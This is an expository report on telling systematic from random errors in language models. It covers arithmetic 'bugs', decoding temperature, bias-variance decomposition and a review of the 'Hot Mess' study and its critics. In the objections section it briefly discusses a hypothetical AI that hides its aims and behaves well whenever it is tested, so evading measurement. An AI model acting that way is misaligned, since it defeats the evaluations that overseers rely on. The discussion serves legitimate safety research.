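# Repeated and Shared Errors in Language Models as Evidence of a Systematic Property

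## What makes a failure systematic rather than random?

A large language model asked the same question ten times may give several different wrong answers, which is a random failure, or the same wrong answer every time, which is a systematic one. Models from competing companies sometimes give that same wrong answer too. Researchers treat this repetition as evidence of a stable cause, either in the model itself or in something several models share. Users can often get rid of a random error by asking again, but this doesn't help with a systematic one.

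Researchers who study how children learn arithmetic faced this problem decades earlier. A child who writes 52 − 38 = 26 may have slipped, or may always subtract the smaller digit from the larger (5 − 3 = 2 and 8 − 2 = 6), whichever is on top, and so never borrow. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, whose 1978 article on such "bugs" became the starting point for later work, built computer models of faulty procedures like this one. A year earlier, in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues had worked out that the same bug gives 14222 for 15300 − 9522, instead of 5778. Someone who identifies the bug on one worksheet can predict the child's wrong answers on the next.

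Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, call a child's errors systematic if some procedure produces the wrong answers. They accepted such a procedure, or bug, only when it generated the child's answers to an entire test, digit by digit, so a match was unlikely to be a coincidence. They did not deny that children also make random slips.

Systematic and random errors are hard to tell apart by eye. One teacher believed for much of a school year that a pupil's arithmetic errors were random, and Brown and colleagues thought so too at first. Whenever a column came to ten or more, the pupil wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units digit, so that 2975 + 1828 became 3191. But according to Orey and Burton's *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (1992), diagnostic programs of this type failed to diagnose about half of the children. Some of those children were presumably careless, and others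 may have had bugs that nobody had catalogued.

### Systematic and random error

In measurement science, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines systematic error as the part of an error that, over repeated measurements, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", and random error as the part that varies unpredictably. A kitchen scale that reads 20 grams heavy has a systematic error, and the flicker in its last digit is random error. Averaging many weighings removes the flicker but leaves the 20 grams. IUPAC's older definition of *systematic error* is based on the same averaging: the mean of infinitely many repeat measurements, minus the true value. For a language model, a run is one answer, or one attempt by an AI agent, produced from a fresh start. The part of the error that remains after averaging many runs on one task is the model's bias, and the part that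 comes from differences between runs is its variance.

The schoolchild's error counts as systematic because it "varies in a predictable manner." The smaller-from-larger bug makes the answer to 52 − 38 too big by 12 and the answer to 15300 − 9522 too big by 8444, but doesn't affect the answer to 58 − 32. The size of the error changes from problem to problem, but the same rule determines it each time.

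Many tests of language models have answers that are categories, such as A, B, C and D, rather than numbers that can be averaged. IUPAC's term *systematic examination error* covers such cases, and a laboratory example illustrates it. The true category of a sample is B. One set of 29 examinations gives B 8 times, C 9 times, D 8 times and E 4 times, and another gives B 16 times, C 9 times and E 4 times. C and E make up the systematic error because they appear in both sets, while D appears only in the first.

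The engineering definition is stricter than the measurement definition, in which JCGM allows the cause to be unknown. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry taken from an international safety standard, says that a systematic failure has a deterministic link to a certain cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or something similar. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015) adds that some reproducible failures are not systematic. Repeated errors in a language model usually establish a systematic error in the measurement sense well before anyone has the evidence to meet the engineering definition.

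### How a language model produces an answer

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A separate procedure, called decoding, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Decoding usually involves sampling, a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. In effect, it raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "walk" a probability of 0.8 and "drive" 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "walk" rises to about 0.94, and at 2 it falls to about 0.67. At 0, the model always picks the most likely token. Twenty identical answers at temperature 0 are therefore barely more evidence than one,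 because the setting removes most of the random variation that repeated runs would test.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and solve problems. The architecture is the network's design, as distinct from what it learned. Most current models are transformers, and state-space models are an alternative. A session is a conversation or agent run that begins without memory of earlier ones. Within a session, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it works from, so asking again in the same conversation does not give an independent run.

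Some language models make subtraction errors much like the schoolchild's. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) gave subtraction problems to eight pretrained open models from four families, all small by today's standards, using five prompt formats at temperature 0. When the answer should have been negative, the models often produced the right number without its minus sign. OLMo-2-13B answered 3.7% of these problems correctly, or 95.6% ignoring the sign. The post-trained versions scored between 88% and 100%. The error was consistent across many problems and several prompt formats, yet it largely disappeared with further training.

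### Frequent, repeatable, shared, predictable

People run these four properties together, and an error can have any one of them without some of the others.

An error can be frequent without being repeatable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The paper distinguishes them with a measure of consistency, which takes the share of successful runs on each task, p, computes (2p − 1)², and averages the results over tasks. If two agents are both 70% accurate, one that fails the same three tasks out of ten on every run scores 1, while one that fails every task 30% of the time scores 0.16. Erratic failures are common in practice. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet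 4, a 2025 model, responded differently on nearly every sample to a question about being disconnected, and notes that resampling can often fix such failures.

An error that one model repeats need not appear in another. A question that spread on social media in February 2026 asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash your car. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tried six phrasings of the question on seven open models. Six models preferred "walk" for every phrasing, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B always preferred "drive".

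Models can also share errors when no one can predict which questions will produce them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice among three wrong options. The study identifies pairs of models that are likely to agree, such as two from the same company or two that are both accurate, but it offers no rule for predicting the questions on which they will agree.

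A predictable error can be rare. The child with the subtraction bug gets full marks on any worksheet that needs no borrowing. In the car-wash study, the bias towards walking weakened smoothly with distance, and the six failing models switched to "drive" somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. A test that only used car washes 10 kilometres away would have missed the error. Conversely, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested twelve models on 1,145 questions with a similar hidden obstacle, and even the best model avoided the error only 54.8% of the time. But they had selected questions that made a model fail, so that figure doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use.

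In this report, a failure is "predictable" if someone can state a failure pattern, meaning a kind of error and the conditions under which to expect it, and then find that pattern in cases that weren't used to identify it. Some of this literature uses the word more narrowly. For Rabanser and colleagues, it means that an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate.

### Levels of repetition

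How much a repeated error proves depends on what the tester changed between tries. Metrologists classify repetition in a similar way. The JCGM vocabulary defines a *repeatability condition of measurement*, in which everything stays the same and little time passes, and a reproducibility condition, in which the places, operators and instruments differ. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* includes an intermediate condition, in which the procedure and place stay fixed over a longer period while other things may change. Six levels are useful for language models.

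| What changes | What a persistent error excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt, sampling on) | An unlucky draw of tokens | The wording, the settings, the model, the test |
| The wording | A quirk of one phrase | The substance of the question, the model, the test |
| The session | Earlier text or saved memory | The model, the developer's standing instructions, the test |
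| The model version | A fault peculiar to one version | Data and methods carried over between versions, the test |
| The developer | One company's private data, methods or instructions | Public training text, common methods, similar architectures, the test |
| The architecture | A design feature that only one architecture has | Training text, the task itself, the test |

Each exclusion applies to an explanation offered as the whole story. Two models could still reach the same wrong answer for two unrelated reasons.

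The car-wash question has been tested at several of these levels. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, ran the bare question 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and got no correct answers. With an added template that made the model spell out the situation and the task before answering, 85% of answers were correct. The model's error therefore depends on the conditions, and a description that omits them is incomplete. Related failures have also persisted across new versions, although all four models tested now have successors. On Wu and colleagues' questions, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided the trap 44.5% of the time and Opus 4.7 54.8%, while GPT-5.4 avoided it 41.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 45.5%.

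A persistent error is most informative when the test changed a lot, while an error that disappears is most informative when the test changed little. Switching developers changes the training text, the post-training and usually some details of the architecture at once, so any of these could explain why an error disappeared. The missing minus sign disappeared between two versions of the same model, which points much more directly to post-training.

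### From repetition to a cause

The argument from repetition to a systematic property has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The error recurs under conditions that the tester can state.
2. Chance does not explain the recurrence.
3. The test did not create it.
4. Therefore a stable cause exists.

The second premise needs a null model, a calculation of how much repetition would appear without the supposed cause. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had chosen between walking and driving at random with equal probability, the chance of 20 wrong answers in a row would have been about one in a million. The result therefore rules out a 50/50 guess, but it does not show that the model always fails, because a model that is right one time in ten would still produce 20 failures in a row about 12% of the time. The third premise can fail even when the repetition is perfect. If the answer key is wrong, every capable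 model will be marked wrong each time for giving the correct answer.

Even if all three premises are secure, the conclusion does not identify the cause. Brown and colleagues turned their program into a game in which teachers diagnosed a simulated pupil. The pupil answered 17 + 5 with 13. One team decided that the pupil was adding the carry digit to the units digit in the same column (7 + 5 = 12, and 1 + 2 = 3). The pupil's answers to the team's two test sums, 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, also fitted this rule. But for 21 + 39 the rule gives 51, and the pupil answered 15. Adding up all the digits gives the pupil's answer to every one of these sums. Researchers had the same difficulty with real children. In *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, Young and O'Shea (1981) offered a different and simpler explanation of the errors that Brown and Burton had analysed.

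Language models pose the same problem. Two of the models that Wu and colleagues tested, GLM-5.1 and Doubao-Seed-2.0, fell into the trap on more than 70% of questions. Doubao mostly went ahead without mentioning the obstacle (60.0% of all questions), while GLM more often pointed it out and went ahead anyway (44.0%). Jobanputra and colleagues studied the missing minus signs by training simple classifiers on the internal activity of three of the models that left them out. The classifiers could read off the correct sign more than 99% of the time, so the information was inside the models but missing from their answers. Nobody could have distinguished this from a failure to work out the sign by looking only at the wrong answers, however often they recurred.

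## How do repeated runs separate bias from random error?

Repeated runs can show how much of an error is bias and how much is variance, but they cannot identify its cause. A tester can calculate this split, which statisticians call the bias-variance decomposition, from a model's answers to a single question.

### Splitting the error on one question

Suppose a question has options A, B, C and D, and A is correct. Letters can't be averaged, so we write each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and B becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared error of a run is the sum of the squared differences between its list and the list for A. A correct run scores 0, and any wrong run scores 1² + 1² = 2.

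Suppose a model answers A in 20% of runs, B in 70%, C in 10% and D never. Its average answer is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1, 0). Since 80% of its runs are wrong, its average squared error is 0.8 × 2 = 1.60, which has two parts:

- Squared bias is the squared distance from the correct answer to the average: (1 − 0.2)² + 0.7² + 0.1² + 0² = 1.14.
- Variance is the average squared distance from the average to the individual runs. For answers written this way, it equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares: 1 − (0.2² + 0.7² + 0.1² + 0²) = 0.46.

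The squared bias and the variance across runs always add up to the mean squared error. The gap between the correct answer and any run equals the gap between the correct answer and the average of the runs, plus the gap between that average and the run. Squaring this sum gives the two squared gaps and a cross term, which averages to zero across runs because deviations from an average cancel out.

A second model answers A in 20% of runs, B in 30%, and C and D in 25% each. Its accuracy and total error are the same as the first model's, but the error splits into 0.855 squared bias and 0.745 variance. The table adds three other cases. Its last column shows the variance divided by the total error, which Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence.

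| Shares of A, B, C, D (A correct) | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1, 0 | 1.14 | 0.46 | 1.60 | 0.29 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.855 | 0.745 | 1.60 | 0.47 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The third row is a model that guesses uniformly at random, with no preference for any wrong option. Half of its error still counts as bias, because its average answer is far from A. Bias in this sense can therefore occur without a stable preference for one wrong answer. To establish a preference, a tester has to look at how the wrong answers are distributed. If the first model had spread its wrong answers evenly, B would have come up in about 8 of 30 runs, so 21 runs with B would be strong evidence that the model favours B.

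Error-incoherence depends on only two things. If q is the failure rate, and c is the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same, then

error-incoherence = 1 − q(1 + c)/2.

The ratio falls when wrong answers concentrate on one option, as it should. But it also rises when the model becomes more accurate, even if its wrong answers are just as concentrated. When all of a model's errors are the same option, c is 1 and the ratio equals the model's accuracy, so the last row scores 0.80 even though every error is B.

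### How many runs are enough?

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 30 runs, this chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. So 30 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

| Runs with no failure | Highest failure rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
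| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For larger samples, 3 divided by the number of runs approximates the limit. The same limits apply to the success rate of a model that has failed in every run.

Small samples also distort the split between bias and variance. With a single run, the average equals the run, so the measured variance is zero and the whole error looks like bias. With K runs, the measured variance is on average only (K − 1)/K of the true variance, and the rest is counted as squared bias. For the model that answers B 70% of the time, three runs would give, on average, a squared bias of about 1.29 and a variance of 0.31, instead of 1.14 and 0.46. At 30 runs, the variance is only about 3% too low. Multiplying the measured variance by K/(K − 1) corrects it.

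Hägele and colleagues knew of no unbiased estimators for their measures, so they checked how many runs they needed. They drew smaller samples from 100 runs of OpenAI's o3-mini and found that the estimates of bias and variance levelled off at around 30 runs. This was true of averages over all questions, but not necessarily of each question, where further runs can still produce rare answers. Thirty runs can therefore describe a model's errors on a benchmark fairly well without establishing whether it has a stable bias on a particular question.

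More runs cannot make up for too few questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from testing on a limited sample of possible questions. Repeating the same questions reduces only prediction noise, so its benefit depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between questions rather than between runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy* (2026) reports values from 0.59 to 0.95 for different models on a code benchmark. Compared with running each question once, unlimited runs would reduce the standard error of a model's overall score by only 2.5% at 0.95 and by 23% at 0.59. Adding questions is therefore usually the better way to measure a model's accuracy, but testing whether its errors are stable requires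 more runs.

### Changing the wording

A bias measured on a single prompt may come from the prompt's phrasing. If the tester asks the question in several ways, the effects of phrasing appear as variation between answers, and any bias that remains after averaging is more likely to concern the subject itself.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used this method to test whether the probability judgments of seven current models agree with one another, as the law of total probability requires. In one of his problems, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them may be careful or careless. The correct probability that this source is careful is 0.258. The plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if the source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance must therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked the models for each of these probabilities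 in a separate session, so that no answer could influence another. He then compared each model's direct answer for the overall chance with the value calculated from its other answers.

The residual is the gap, in log-odds, between the probability a model gives directly and the probability calculated from its parts. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). If the parts gave 0.307 but the model answered 0.35 directly, the residual would be about 0.2. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

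A residual could come from a real inconsistency or from the wording, so Potash asked some of the questions in three ways: "What is the probability that...", "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...". His model of the result is

r(i, k) = μ(i) + e(i, k),

where r(i, k) is the residual on problem i with wording k, μ(i) is the part that stays the same across wordings, and e(i, k) is noise with variance σ². He estimated σ² by taking the variance across the three wordings of each problem and averaging over problems. The persistent part then follows from

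mean of μ² = mean of r̄² − σ²/3,

where r̄ is a problem's average residual over the three wordings. The square root of the result is the persistent residual, which Potash set to zero if the estimate came out negative. The subtraction is needed because an average of three noisy numbers is still noisy, with variance σ²/3. Without it, a model with no persistent inconsistency at all would appear to have some. This is the same leak from variance into squared bias that affects small numbers of runs.

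| Model | Mean size of residual, one wording | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Rewording noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 |
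| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 |

Noise was larger than the persistent residual in every model, but the persistent residual was clearly above zero in four: GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Separating the two helps when comparing GLM and Gemini, which look equally inconsistent with a single wording, at 0.26. Potash attributes most of GLM's residual to instability, which averaging would reduce, whereas much of Gemini's persists. With only 83 comparisons from 57 problems, the intervals for these two models overlap, so this difference is only suggestive.

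The persistent part was mostly specific to each problem. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its own parts implied, and Gemini's tended to be lower, but these overall tendencies were small compared with the variation between problems, so adding or subtracting a constant wouldn't fix either model. The models were almost perfectly consistent on synthetic problems that stated every number. The residuals were largest on problems that involved a chain of linked claims and described the evidence only in words, averaging 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini.

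Within every model, answers with larger residuals tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some of this correlation is automatic, because if two answers to the same question disagree, at least one must be wrong. But a residual of zero doesn't make an answer correct, since a model can be consistently wrong about both the whole and the parts.

Potash asked each wording only once, so what he calls rewording noise also includes ordinary variation between runs. Separating the two requires running each wording several times. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They asked 20 short factual questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat, and ran each version 20 times. Another model then sorted the 60 answers to each question into groups, separating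 answers that no one could sincerely hold together.

Graham and colleagues measured the spread of answers by entropy, H, which is zero when all the answers fall into one group and grows as they divide more evenly among more groups. If G is the group an answer falls into and V is the version of the question, then

H(G) = I(G; V) + H(G | V).

H(G | V) is the average spread among runs of the same version, and I(G; V) is the extra spread that comes from changing the version. Wherever there was much spread, H(G | V) was several times larger than I(G; V). Most of the spread came from models that the researchers had deliberately trained on narrow and often harmful data. The ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic each took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions. These questions were easy, such as whether lightning can strike twice, so the result may not apply to Potash's problems.

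### The Hot Mess study

The best-known attempt to measure the split between bias and variance in language models grew out of an argument about AI risk. Many researchers worry that a very capable AI would pursue the wrong goal consistently and competently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that this assumes such an AI would be "supercoherent", whereas humans are intelligent and also "a hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour. In January 2026, Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, measured what fraction of a model's error is variance and how this fraction changes as tasks get longer and models get larger.

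Their main formula uses logarithms instead of squared distances. Each run assigns a probability to every option, and the error of a run is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The average answer, written f̄, is a geometric mean: take the average logarithm of each option's probability over all runs, convert back, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The error then splits exactly:

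average of −ln f(correct) = −ln f̄(correct) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f).

Here f is the set of probabilities from a single run, and KL is Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term on the right is the bias term (in place of squared bias) and the second is the variance. If the correct answer is A, a run that answers "B" gives A a probability of zero, which would make the error infinite, so the researchers replaced zeros with one in a trillion. A wrong answer then has an error of about 27.6. For a whole set of questions, they divided the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

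They collected at least 30 runs per question. For the multiple-choice tests, these came from ten different sets of worked examples placed before the question, with three runs for each set, so the variance includes some effect of the prompt. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, with Gemma 3 and Llama 3 added for comparisons of size. All of these were available by the summer of 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The tasks were:

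- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Here Claude Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models gave a probability for each option, while the open models picked a letter.
- SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs real software and unit tests check the result. A test that passes in 60% of runs contributes an error of 0.4, of which 0.16 is squared bias and 0.24 is variance.
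- Questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Some were multiple-choice. Others were open-ended and had no single correct answer, so the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied.
- A synthetic task, in which they trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

The clearest result from Hägele and colleagues was that error-incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer, across their tasks and models. Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so they also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter runs, although accuracy was similar. Error-incoherence also rose when software agents took more actions. By contrast, setting a larger reasoning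 budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

Model size had a mixed effect. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the trend was flat or upward, and noisy. Gemma 3 behaved similarly, but Llama 3 showed no rise even on the hardest questions. On the synthetic task, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance. But the largest had only about 5 million parameters, and all ran at temperature 0, so their variance came from different starting points and not from random sampling. The paper also includes a survey from Sohl-Dickstein's original post, in which one group ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent, but only 11 people did the ranking.

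Finally, the researchers tested whether averaging helps by collecting 320 runs of o4-mini on each GPQA question and averaging the probabilities over groups of up to 32 runs. Averaging E independent runs should divide the variance by E and leave the bias unchanged, and they observed this when they used squared error. In the four-option example, averaging ten runs of the model that answers B 70% of the time would reduce its error from 1.60 to 1.14 + 0.046, or about 1.19, and no number of runs could reduce it below 1.14. The error of the model that scatters its answers would fall from 1.60 to about 0.93. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the real world, because the agent usually cannot undo an action and try again.

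They concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to be inconsistent, and so to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They made an exception for goals that developers specify badly in training. They argued that the bias remaining after training comes partly from failing to learn the training objective and partly from the objective itself being wrong. Better models should reduce only the first part. They believed that wrong objectives were not a serious problem in their own tasks, so the study doesn't measure bias from that source.

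### Objections and replies

RobertM criticized the paper in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. One of his objections is that a ratio does not show how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence close to 1, and he saw no reason to conclude that it would not pursue harmful goals. Conversely, a broken program that always gives the same output would count as perfectly coherent.

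Sohl-Dickstein answered that a high ratio would still be good news, because any wrong goal the model pursued would not stay the same from one run to the next. But this does not follow from the ratio alone. An agent that takes the same harmful action in 1 run out of every 100, and behaves correctly in the rest, has an error-incoherence of 0.99 by the squared-error formula and practically 1 by the logarithmic one, even though its failures are identical. The ratio shows that running the agent again would usually avoid the failure, but finding out whether the failures resemble each other requires comparing them.

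RobertM also objected that lack of ability is not the same as a wrong goal. The small transformers in the synthetic task had a large bias because they could not follow the path to the lowest point, not because they were aiming somewhere else. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found this distinction between ability and propensity confusing. The objection seems right, and the missing minus signs in the subtraction study are an example. Those errors were highly systematic, but nobody would infer that the models wanted positive answers. A large bias would appear whether a model had a wrong goal or lacked some skill.

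The two sides also disagree about deception. RobertM argued that the paper assumes away an AI that hides its aims. Sohl-Dickstein responded that such an AI would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. That is true once the AI acts on those aims. But RobertM later pointed out that if it behaves well whenever it is tested, the measurements won't record the failure.

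One commenter defended the paper's reasoning, if not its tone. If training produces a powerful planner with the wrong goal, the planner should identify the best action for that goal and take it every time, so its failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures are therefore evidence that training did not produce such a planner, though the commenter considered this evidence extremely weak. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player varies its moves, and a good creative writer varies what they write. The decomposition is meaningful only where each task has one correct outcome, which is why Hägele and colleagues limited it to tasks with well-defined targets.

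The result about length has a different problem, because the experiments don't show what explains it. Some wrong options may have no plausible short argument in their favour but several plausible long ones. Long runs would then scatter over more options because of the questions, whatever model was answering them. Or uncertainty may cause long reasoning, instead of the other way round. Comparing long and short runs of the same question controls for the question's overall difficulty, but not for either of these possibilities.

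Newer evidence on reasoning length is limited. Potash compared three wordings of each problem and found that wordings that led to more reasoning didn't produce larger or smaller residuals in any of his seven models. He measured how inconsistent a set of answers was, not what fraction of the error was variance, so his finding doesn't contradict the earlier result. It does suggest that longer reasoning doesn't worsen every kind of inconsistency.

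The authors accepted some of the criticism. One of them wrote on LessWrong that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, which he said they had written much more hastily than the paper. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with model intelligence as "inconsistent". They still call the link with length their most robust finding. Sohl-Dickstein continued to defend the paper, arguing that measured trends in the types of error are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

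### Measuring the same data again

In October 2026, Graham and colleagues re-examined the formula and the raw data. They showed that when each run is a single letter, the logarithmic measure has a simple approximate form. If g is the share of runs that give the correct answer and m is the share that give the most common answer, then

error-incoherence ≈ (1 − m)/(1 − g).

When the most common answer is the correct one, m equals g and the ratio is about 1, no matter how rarely the model makes a mistake. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented results from nine runs. A model that was right eight times and wrong once scored 1.000, and one that gave the same wrong answer eight times and was right once scored 0.125. A model that split its answers evenly among three options scored 0.940.

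The choice of formula also changes the error-incoherence values in the four-option example. The model that answers B 70% of the time scores 0.29 by squared error and 0.38 by the logarithmic formula. The model that scatters its answers scores 0.47 and 0.85, and a uniform guesser scores 0.50 and 0.93. Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with both formulas, but values from one cannot be compared with values from the other.

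The bigger problem is that when models of different sizes take the same test, the stronger one can have higher error-incoherence even though its answers vary on fewer questions. Suppose a weak model always gets 40 questions out of 100 right, always gives the same wrong answer to 50, and gets the other 10 right in 60% of runs. A strong model always gets 95 right and gets the other 5 right in 60% of runs. The strong model's answers vary on half as many questions, but its error-incoherence is 1, compared with 0.07 for the weak model, because it has no questions that it always gets wrong. With squared error the figures are 0.60 and 0.04, so changing the formula doesn't remove the effect.

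Graham and colleagues therefore applied four other measures to the original data: the entropy of the answers, how often two runs disagree, how often a run differs from the model's most common answer, and how often a model fails a question that it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, both on the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA. Larger models were more consistent by all four measures, even in the two families where error-incoherence had risen.

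These results are compatible because the measures capture different things. Error-incoherence helps someone who already has a wrong answer decide whether to try again, while the other measures show how often the model's answer changes between runs. The re-analysis undermines the claim that a higher ratio means larger models are less stable. It weakens the finding about length much less. Accuracy falls on questions that take longer reasoning, which by itself would tend to lower the ratio, but the ratio rises.

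Graham and colleagues also argue that a stable model can give varying answers. A question may be ambiguous, so the model interprets it differently on different runs. Or the model may have no preference but be forced to choose. When one group of researchers made models choose between saving people from different countries, the models picked each country with a certain probability. When another group added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. The question about disconnection that Sonnet 4 answered differently on nearly every run may be a similar case. Hägele and colleagues had picked that question because its answers were among the most variable in their data.

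To test this, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with a clear meaning and either high stakes or an obvious answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They ran each question 20 times on 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Sonnet 4. Each model took a single position across all 20 runs on between 71% and 94% of the questions. The judge could find contradictions where they existed. GPT-4.1 took the same position all 20 times it was asked who it was, while a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. But the researchers acknowledge that the questions favour ordinary models, because developers train their models to answer such questions consistently.

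## Why does a model give the same wrong answer in session after session?

A model can repeat a wrong answer without any memory of earlier sessions, because every session starts from the same learned probabilities. If these favour a wrong answer even slightly, the way people run the model can turn that preference into the same error in every session.

### How decoding amplifies a preference

Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.55 and the right one 0.45. At temperature 1, decoding uses these probabilities as they are, so the model is wrong 55% of the time. At temperature 0.5, decoding squares both numbers and rescales them, and the chance of the wrong answer becomes 0.3025/(0.3025 + 0.2025), or about 60%. At temperature 0, the model always picks the more likely answer, so it is wrong every time.

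The network gives each token a score y, called a logit, and at temperature T a token's probability is proportional to e^(y/T), as *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) sets out. With two candidates, the log-odds of the wrong answer at temperature T are its log-odds at temperature 1 divided by T. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.55 at temperature 1, its log-odds are 0.20. At temperature 0.1, its log-odds rise to 2.0 and its probability to 0.88.

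| Temperature | Wrong answer at 0.51 | At 0.55 | At 0.75 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 75% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 60% | 90% | 99.7% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 73% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At temperature 0, a model that barely favors a wrong answer repeats it as consistently as one that gives it a probability near 1. Repetition at low temperatures is therefore weak evidence of a strong preference. If a model gives the wrong answer in 100 runs out of 100 at temperature 0.2, its error rate at that temperature is at least 97%, with 95% confidence. At temperature 1, this corresponds to a probability of at least about two thirds for the wrong answer. The same 100 failures at temperature 1 would put that probability above 97%. Sampling at temperature 1 is therefore a better way to measure the preference, but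 how often users see the error depends on the temperature they get.

The calculation is exact only when one token decides the answer. Most current models write out reasoning first, and temperature affects every token of it. Suppose a model can start solving a problem in three ways. The first has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to the wrong answer, while the other two have a probability of 0.3 each and always lead to the right one. The model is right 60% of the time at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it always starts the first way and is always wrong. So an error that never varies at temperature 0 may not be the model's most common answer at temperature 1.

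### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Commercial services often return different texts for the same prompt even at temperature 0, where a model should in theory always produce the same text. The cause is rounding, because computers store numbers to a limited precision and the order of additions can therefore change a sum. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

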